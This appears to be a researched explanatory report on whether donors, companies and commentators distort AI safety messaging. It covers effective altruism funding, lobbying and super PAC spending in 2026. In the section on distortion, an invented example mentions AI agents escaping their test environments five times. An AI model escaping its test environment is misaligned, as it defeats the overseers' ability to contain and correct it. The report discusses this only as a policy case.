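# Whether think tanks, law firms and influencers distort what the AI safety field says

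## What is being claimed, and by whom?

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates who work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them worry above all about catastrophe and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The worst outcomes they discuss are called existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some of these people work at universities and small institutes, and others work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

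Critics from quite different groups argue that the field's warnings reflect someone's interests. Some point to rich donors, some to AI companies, and some to a small community that funds and hires its own members. These are separate accusations, but people regularly offer evidence for one as if it proved another. Most of the critics are American, as are most of the reporters who cover them.

### Effective altruism and its donors

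Much of the AI safety field's early money came from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or time. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, traces it to a small group of Oxford students who tried to apply his 1972 essay on famine and found that some charities do hundreds of times more good than others. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asked its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Some members later took up longtermism, which *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes as the belief that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. That belief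 led them to focus on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By 2022 the movement's first candidate for political office had run in an Oregon primary and lost, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022).

Critics repeatedly name the same few donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, the foundation that older sources call Open Philanthropy. Another donor, Jaan Tallinn, helped develop Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried was among the most visible donors until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison, which ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) says badly damaged the reputation of effective altruism. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so they have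 links to a frontier lab as well as to the nonprofits.

The dispute over motives began before 2023 but grew louder that year. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that many researchers who study bias, discrimination and other present harms attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers. Not every signatory believed in those dangers either. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* pointed out that many had signed to draw attention to other risks.

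The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

### The claim that donors manufacture fear

The best-known phrase in the dispute, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar and later became co-chair of the president's technology advisory council. In 2025 Sacks told Republicans that warnings about AI job losses were part of an "influence operation" by effective altruist billionaires who wanted global control of AI. He described an "astroturfed campaign", meaning a paid or centrally organised campaign presented as a grassroots one. At the time he called the organisers the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". By November 2025 he was using the shorter name.

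Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported the reasoning behind Sacks's claim. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has catalogued hundreds of groups that promote strict rules for advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small circle of EA donors, puts the total above $1 billion, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited an opinion poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the American figure to "propaganda money".

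That last step has the least evidence behind it. A gap between two countries could come from differences in fears about work, trust in government, or what people feel free to tell a pollster, and a poll of this kind does not record who had heard a donor-funded message. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, raised another difficulty with Roytburg. Most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had produced the fear, one would expect it to resemble the messages they funded. Sacks can answer that job-loss warnings belong to the same campaign, as he told Republicans, but this makes the supposed campaign very broad. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a long 2025 rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, objects that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts label nearly any unease about technology "doomer",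 and that job losses have nothing to do with existential risk.

Sacks also argues that humans remain in control of AI, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. Readers can assess that argument without knowing who funds whom.

In Europe, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation close to the liberal Free Democratic Party, holds that the existential risk debate "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network around effective altruism (EA) shaped research agendas, public discourse and political decisions. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes a milder claim. It attributes the discourse on AI risk to two communities, EA and "rationality" (a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning), and asks journalists to reflect that in their coverage. Someone could agree that journalists should provide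 this context and still think the warnings are correct.

In September 2026 the claim became something close to a government message. An official Defense Department account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collected these statements and described them as a social media campaign. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Trump called the danger a hoax. He compared those who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change in a post reproduced in Mother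 Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), and promised, without naming anyone, that the public would soon learn they were working for people hostile to American interests.

The administration was less united than its posts suggested. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met almost daily for months with officials worried about the lack of safeguards, after Sacks persuaded Trump in May to drop an executive order on oversight.

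In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, published by Axios on 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported that a memo they had obtained had begun circulating within the White House that week. Its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. A November AFP story, which Khaleej Times ran as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called the text "a White House memo", which suggests an official origin that the Axios account does not support. No published evidence shows that the White House commissioned or adopted it.

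The adviser's memo said that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a jibe at the movement's work on animal welfare. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of the EA network. The ties are partly real. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent who once ran a philanthropy active in AI safety and now works at Anthropic. Neither sibling identifies as an effective altruist, though AFP reports that Dario is considered a key figure in EA's early days. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying these directly to Dario Amodei. None of this bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

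### The claim that danger talk serves the AI companies

Critics in AI ethics and civil society think talk of existential risk benefits the AI industry itself. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. The cigarette executives decided to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. AI executives, he argues, do the opposite by advertising enormous hypothetical dangers, which makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. They also present themselves as the only people able to handle what they have built. He doubts that anyone planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

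His evidence is mainly the timing of events. US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the existential risk framing from a letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This timing fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and officials revised their view of what such systems might become.

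Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Its position paper, *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), makes a complaint that does not depend on any corporate strategy. The paper objects to "false precision", the use of mathematical language to cover ignorance about the future, and to an "illusion of neutrality". Everyone opposes extinction, so a focus on it can look impartial while drawing attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify.

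Bristow and colleagues, who try to mediate between the camps, list what companies stand to gain when people talk about existential risk: publicity for a product that sounds powerful, rules that burden smaller rivals, easier recruitment and more investment. They add that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. On this account, even a sincere, unpaid warning can help a company. In the LessWrong rebuttal, the author disputes the premise, at least for 2025, maintaining that OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly been playing down existential risk in public and that many people worried about the risk thought Anthropic had sold out.

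Kayser-Bril's claim that fear of AI shields the industry from regulation is in tension with Sacks's claim that it threatens the American industry with regulation. Both could be partly right, since a rule may hurt some firms and protect others, but anyone who asserts both needs to explain who gains. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan newsletter piece in The Dossier, attempts to do so. It describes an ideological network of "doomers" and accuses Amodei of building a cartel in which compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors.

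### The claim that funding and insularity narrow the field's thinking

Some people inside the field make a quieter complaint. If a few funders pay for much of the work, and researchers, grant-makers and reviewers share the same universities, forums and friends, many people will work on some questions and almost nobody on others. This can happen without any plot or insincerity. Young researchers learn which projects get grants. Nobody may raise the objections that a lawyer, a sociologist or an engineer from another tradition would think of at once, and researchers may start to treat agreement among colleagues as confirmation.

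Outsiders in AI ethics say something similar in harsher terms. According to Bristow and colleagues, these critics say the alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems do what people want) consists largely of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who present their own priorities as humanity's. Survey data on EA give this description some support. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and about 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. However, EA overlaps with the AI safety field but is not the same population. Even if the field is similarly uniform, its views may still be right.

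The field contains dissent. Bristow and colleagues point to alignment researchers who have criticised colleagues for being too narrowly technical or for dismissing harms short of extinction, and to others who want people to stop quoting "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It is harder to tell how much this dissent changes what gets funded.

### What the defenders answer

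Defenders first reply that the concern is older than the funding. Singer notes that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in the 1950s about machines that might turn on their makers, decades before any of the donors could fund anything. This shows that billionaires did not invent the worry, but not whether it would be as prominent today without them. On that question, some of the field's admirers agree with its critics. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference in New York in October 2026, said that without EA's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. He meant this as praise, while the Friedrich Naumann Foundation makes nearly the same causal claim as an accusation.

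The other reply is that an argument has to be answered on its merits. Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people agree a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy answered Sacks similarly, saying that it supports nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern.

By November 2026 the effective altruism (EA) movement had begun to answer its critics. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that the attention was a chance to explain them better. He also objected to equating EA with AI safety, saying that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it good that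 EA has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". These answers count against the picture of a single-minded cartel. But Robinson's point about money doesn't address critics of concentrated funding, who are asking how much of AI safety's money comes from EA donors. That share can be large even if only a small part of EA's giving goes to AI.

### Why a speaker's interests matter, and how much

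Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Someone who sells fire extinguishers has a reason to say that your kitchen is on fire, but it may still be on fire. The memo's passages on shrimp and veganism encourage this mistake, and so does any reply to Sacks that only mentions his investments.

A speaker's interests still matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word, as they do with testimony. Listeners can check the premises of an argument, so it hardly matters who makes it. But testimony is less reliable when the speaker has a motive to give it whether or not it is true. Public debate about AI relies heavily on testimony, since few people can inspect a frontier model. Adelstein himself relied on it when he told Roytburg that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of human extinction. His claim was about what those developers believe, so it is fair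 to ask what they gain by saying they believe it.

A warning from an expert whose income depends on alarm carries little information, but it gives a listener no reason to think the danger less likely than before. Suppose the listener gives some danger a 10% chance of being real. An expert with no stake in the matter might warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so a warning from that expert multiplies the odds by eight and raises the listener's estimate to about 47%. An expert whose income depends on alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, so the same warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the estimate to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

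Reassurances about AI should also be discounted when the speaker has an interest in giving them. According to the Daily Beast, Sacks helped write federal AI rules while keeping financial ties to a venture capital firm with extensive stakes in the sector. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he has also launched an AI super PAC, a political committee that may spend without limit on elections but must name its donors. Whether a frontier lab's interests make its warnings more or less credible is disputed. The warnings deserve extra weight if they drive away customers and invite regulation, since the lab would then be speaking against its own interest, but less weight if Kayser-Bril is right about what labs gain from them.

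### When an interest becomes a distortion

Everyone in this dispute has interests, so having an interest is weak evidence of distortion. Here, distortion means that interests have caused a message to fail at least one of four tests: independence, accuracy, disclosure and balance.

In a hypothetical case, a foundation worried about loss of control of AI gives a small policy institute $500,000. In a published report, the institute says that AI agents have escaped their test environments five times and recommends requiring developers to disclose such escapes. Its director repeats the argument in a newspaper column, and the legislature holds a hearing.

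| Test | Question | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Would it be said without the money? | Yes. The director made the same proposal in a lecture three years before the grant. |
| Accuracy | Does it fit the evidence? | In part. Four escapes have good documentation; the fifth is a rumour that the staff kept in to please the foundation. |
| Disclosure | Can the audience see who pays? | In the report, yes. In the column, no. |
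| Balance | Are other well-supported concerns pushed out? | Yes. Only the institute can afford to send witnesses, so a researcher with solid evidence on biased hiring software goes unheard. |

The institute is guilty of distortion in three places, but the recommendation may still be sound, since four documented escapes could justify a reporting rule. The cause of each failure also matters. If the staff had misread a source on the fifth escape, the report would contain an ordinary error in which the foundation played no part.

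Independence is the hardest of the four to judge, because money can act in two ways. A donor may select people who already hold a view and pay them to work on it full time, or a grant may influence what its recipients say, through instructions or, more often, because they can guess what the donor would like. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are deeply worried about AI, and a donor funds 15 of those 20 to write and speak while nobody funds the other 80. No one has changed their opinion or said anything insincere, but a journalist who calls the people with the most publications on the subject will hear mostly worry and overestimate how common it is.

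Selection therefore shows up in the balance of a debate more than in any one person's statements, and the remedy is to fund people with other views or to count opinions properly. The best evidence about influence is a dated record of what someone said before and after the money arrived. The director's old lecture shows that the money did not influence the institute's proposal, whereas a sudden change of position soon after a grant would suggest influence. Such a record would still omit any objection that a grantee thought of and decided not to publish.

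## Who pays for AI safety work, and how does that compare with industry spending?

Coefficient Giving gives more money to AI safety than all the field's other large philanthropic funders combined. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. These sums cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and helping new organisations start.

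The increase was still uncertain in March, when Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Individual grants have also grown. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

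Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and a little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025, some of it to work on nuclear risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave around $30 million. Schmidt Sciences and a handful of small funds together gave perhaps $30 million. Adding Coefficient's $351 million brings the total to roughly $500 million, about 70% of it from Coefficient.

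That share is a rough estimate, because several of the smaller figures are guesses from public announcements and some money appears twice when one funder passes it to another. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who tried to map the whole field, describes the difficulty. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, and part of its work has nothing to do with AI. The 70% also leaves out public money, such as the UK's Alignment Project, and what frontier labs spend on their own safety teams.

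Coefficient's share will probably fall in 2026 even as its giving triples. Longview is on course to give about $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give around $250 million. If those forecasts hold, Coefficient would supply a little over half of the total, and more of the remaining money would come from wealth made in AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn already have a financial connection to the industry as early investors in Anthropic.

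A field-wide average is a poor guide to any one organisation's funding. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks relied on, wrote in Techdirt that over 90% of the center's funds came from Open Philanthropy. A group that dependent on one funder could hardly survive losing it.

### What the billion-dollar estimate counts

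An earlier estimate of the sum that Sacks called "propaganda money" was half as large. In the Techdirt article, which looked back on 2023, Weiss-Blatt put effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (a small fund that began at the Centre for Effective Altruism) and the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm. She took the figures from the funders' websites and public donation databases, and excluded grants for nearer concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs.

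A second summary of such data came to $883 million. In a post on X, preserved in a public bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that neither summary included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. Adding it gave her about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and she settled on "over $1 billion". FLI's money makes up more than half of the lower total and more than two-fifths of the higher one. Both totals mix money that one institute has available with grants that funders have already paid out to many groups.

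Weiss-Blatt's total of $1 billion since 2014 doesn't overstate how much money the field has attracted. If anything it is out of date, because Coefficient alone expects to commit as much in 2026. But comparing the total with a single year of lobbying or a single election makes the field's funding look larger than it is, since the average is less than $100 million a year.

The more serious problem is that the estimate counts technical research together with advocacy. Roytburg reported that Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs. Open Philanthropy also paid for alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AlgorithmWatch, a critic of the field, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, that is 38% of the $883 million. A grant for computing time or an engineer's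 salary does not pay for a publicity campaign. A worrying experiment may still end up in the newspapers and help one, but nobody can work out the size of a campaign from a total like this.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, accepted the half-billion figure and calculated that the money could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. His objection is about priorities, so it would apply even if every grantee were fully independent.

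### Federal lobbying

Companies spend far more on lobbying than safety groups do, though nobody knows exactly how much of that spending concerns AI. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts federal AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million and reports that lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic reached new highs in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. That pace would give about $123 million for the full year, which suggests that the $130 million figure was calculated in a similar way.

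The $92 million figure has errors in both directions. It excludes companies' in-house lobbyists, on whom Meta, Microsoft and Google spend millions more. It also includes the whole fee from any filing that mentioned any of a long list of keywords, including robotics, smart glasses and "internet of things", even if the client had hired the firm mainly for something else.

A cleaner figure can't be had under US law. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires clients and lobbying firms to report who lobbied, on what topics and for how much, but not how much of the fee went to each topic. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a late 2024 report showing that Microsoft paid one firm $60,000 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and two patent bills. Searching for "safety" doesn't help much either, since the word appears in filings about protecting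 children online as well as those about misaligned AI.

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active in 2025 (26%) had reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once that year, up from 11% in 2022. Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of the 6,110 pairings, 5,016 (82%) involved corporations or their trade groups, and the other 1,094 involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

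The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51. Its high rank is a reason not to treat the 82% as a measure of opposition to AI safety rules. A bank, hospital chain or tax-software company may mention AI in a filing because it wants to use the technology, or because it wants someone else held liable when the technology fails.

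Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group founded by a former congressman and funded partly by Coefficient, is the nearest thing to a counterpart on the safety side. According to the political data service Legis1, ARI spent $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026. It had paid three established Washington firms $980,000 and was adding a fourth. ARI's average annual spending on lobbying over that period was a little over 1% of Bloomberg's figure for AI lobbying in 2025.

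But lobbying reports cover only part of what such a group does. The contractor who mapped the field estimates ARI's yearly budget at $20 million or more, with 34 employees. Most of that money evidently goes to things other than registered lobbying, such as the advertising discussed below. Lobbying reports also leave out the companies' spending on press offices and research grants.

### How money passes from a nonprofit to a super PAC

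A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that may do political work without naming its donors, which is why critics call such groups "dark money". A super PAC must name its donors, but when a 501(c)(4) gives to one, the public usually learns only the nonprofit's name and not who funded it.

The main example on the safety side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* traced its funding as follows.

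1. Donors give to Public First Action. The only one whose name is public is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that the group would not use it to influence federal elections.
2. Public First Action keeps part of its money for its own work on AI policy and passes part of it to three super PACs. One, called Public First, is nonpartisan, while Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats and Defending Our Values supports Republicans.
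3. The super PACs report these transfers to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that publishes campaign finance records. By the time of Transformer's article, they came to at least $5.5 million.
4. The super PACs buy advertisements for or against candidates. A voter who looks up the sponsor of one will find the name of Public First Action.

The $5.5 million could not have come from Anthropic's gift because of the condition Anthropic set. Transformer concluded that at least that much must have come from donors who have not identified themselves.

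The condition separates Anthropic from the elections less than it may seem to. If Anthropic's $20 million covers an organisation's staff, polling and issue advertising, the organisation can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself gave $1 million to the Public First network. It also links to a Reuters story of 22 July 2026 about a $20 million gift from Anthropic. Transformer had described a gift of that size before the New York primary, so the company may have given twice.

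Six individuals had given to the super PACs directly, under their own names. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending, and that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but it fails the disclosure test and is a poor fit for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first policy issue.

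At the time, the main industry group, Leading the Future, was more open about its election money. The group, which began in August 2025, named all the donors to its super PAC. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, keeps its donors secret, but Transformer found that the nonprofit was not the group's main tool for influencing elections.

### What each side spent on the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future copied the design of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, and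 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gift as personal. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to the FEC. Money raised by affiliated groups and unpaid pledges could explain the gap. If the $125 million figure is right, two sets of donors provided 60% of it, so the industry's political money is nearly as concentrated as the safety field's philanthropy.

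Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. The total includes Anthropic's money, which went to the opposing side, so it combines both sides' funding.

Spending is easier to compare than fundraising, though the published counts disagree and none is final. In *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, the Ukrainian news site UA.News relayed CNBC's count, which used FEC filings up to 20 October. Leading the Future had spent about $34 million, with about $26 million going to primaries and $8 million to the general election. Groups in favour of stronger safeguards had spent $39 million, with $32.1 million going to primaries and $6.9 million to the general election. Together these come to about $73 million, some $5.5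 million less than the overall total in the same report, which doesn't explain the difference.

PaidForPolitics, a website that tracks interest-group money, reached a different result. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026) reports that, by the website's count at the end of October, groups that wanted looser regulation had spent about $36 million and supporters of tighter oversight about $25.6 million. The two counts nearly agree on the industry side's spending but differ by more than $13 million on the safety side's, probably because the safety side has more groups and each counter has to decide which ones to include. Tomorrow Together, for example, is a Democratic organisation that spent $6.5 million on candidates who called for more AI regulation, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before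 2028*, but it also campaigned on data centres.

By either count, the safety side spent heavily in these elections. In Florida's 25th district, CNBC found that Think Big spent $310,000 in the primaries to support the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Defending Our Values spent nearly $1.6 million to help the Republican, Scott Singer, win his nomination. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, saw the safety side's spending as a sign of "unusual power dynamics" in the AI race.

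Sledge calculates that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Bores is a state legislator who had written an AI safety law. CNBC reports that Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him and Think Big spent $8.3 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Both networks grew cautious after the primaries, and Sledge finds that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

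These sums are small beside the rest of American campaign money. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), which uses filings up to 13 November, counts $777.4 million of outside spending in primaries and $3.2 billion in general-election races with a declared winner. By CNBC's figures, AI groups of both kinds supplied about 7% of the primary spending and less than 0.5% of the general-election spending.

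### Like compared with like

| What is compared | Industry side | Safety side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for federal lobbying | $130 million (all AI lobbying, 2025) | $2.81 million (ARI only, April 2024 to early 2026) | Bloomberg Government; Legis1 |
| Pairings of lobbyist and client, 2025 | 5,016 (corporate clients) | 1,094 (all non-corporate clients) | Tanglis and O’Grady |
| Federal election spending to 20 October 2026 | About $34 million | About $39 million | UA.News, from CNBC |
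| Federal election spending to late October 2026 | About $36 million | About $25.6 million | UA.News, from PaidForPolitics |

By these figures, industry spends far more on lobbying, while election spending is close to even. The first row exaggerates the lobbying gap because it compares a whole sector with one advocacy group; no one has published a total for all safety groups. The second row understates the gap because most unions and universities that lobby on AI are not part of the safety field. Anthropic is hard to classify in every row, because it counts as industry when it lobbies but gives money to the network that opposes Leading the Future.

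The federal totals also leave out state politics, where much AI law originates. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides have been spending there too.

The table omits Coefficient's $351 million because its natural counterpart would be company spending on research, not lobbying in Washington. It would be unfair to compare either Coefficient's or ARI's spending with the industry's $130 million for lobbying, even though the figures are real. The first comparison suggests that the safety field outspends the industry, while the second, using ARI's $2.81 million, suggests that the industry outspends the field almost fifty to one. The table also doesn't measure whether the money changed anyone's mind or vote.

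### The money that lab employees may give

Much larger sums may be on the way. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and many of their employees have pledged part of their equity to charity. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to effective altruism, estimates that well over $100 billion in pledged equity could become available if the companies list above their latest valuations. Not all of that would go to AI safety, and share prices may fall. But if donors gave away a twentieth of $100 billion each year, that would be $5 billion, about five times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient is planning for a wave of new donors but says it doesn't know how large the wave will be or when it will come.

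Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, supports AI safety and thinks this money could do a lot of good in politics, but warns that it may do harm if it arrives soon. Only a handful of organisations in Washington can take it, and in Leicht's view they share one narrow set of tactics. Donors would have to choose between overfunding those few and holding back.

Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have written the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the federal body that works on AI standards. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws, which the industry has long wanted. Leicht concedes that safety advocates could reasonably disagree about this bargain, but the prominent groups rejected it outright. ARI, which Leicht describes as connected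 to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits to liking the draft and thinks it would have failed anyway, but worries that Trahan's treatment may discourage the next politician with an unusual idea for making AI safer.

The other danger is counterspending. Leicht argues that when safety money flows through a few well-known channels, opponents can anticipate it and cancel it out for a fraction of the cost. The New York primary fits this description, since Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Think Big by nearly two to one. But that is only one race, and Leicht notes that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. Leicht also claims that congressional leaders now encourage members to take no position on AI. This would matter more if true, but Leicht cites no documents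 or named witnesses.

Leicht wants many separate organisations and super PACs, each able to speak to a different political camp, and urges future donors to make their interests known before they have the money. Some strategists would answer that one disciplined organisation achieves more than a dozen small ones, and that Democrats, who will drive technology regulation, cannot win against unions and child-safety groups. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks extra money soon stops helping, because once a politician has found a message on AI safety that works, the rest of the budget goes on trying to win an ordinary election. Spending $19 million in New York failed to win one.

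More funding channels would make the safety movement harder to attack as a single bloc, but they could also make it harder for the public to see who is paying. If the same few hundred lab employees funded a conservative group, a labour-friendly group and a pro-business group, the three would seem independent to voters. Hardly anyone would know they shared donors unless each group named them.

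## How do funders and communities shape which ideas the field takes up?

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the AI safety field's philanthropic money, so its grantmakers' opinions about which projects look promising matter a great deal. Researchers are also influenced by their mentors, by the websites they and their friends read, and by wanting their colleagues' respect. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share assumptions and methods and advise policymakers.

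*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going, drawing on web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other.

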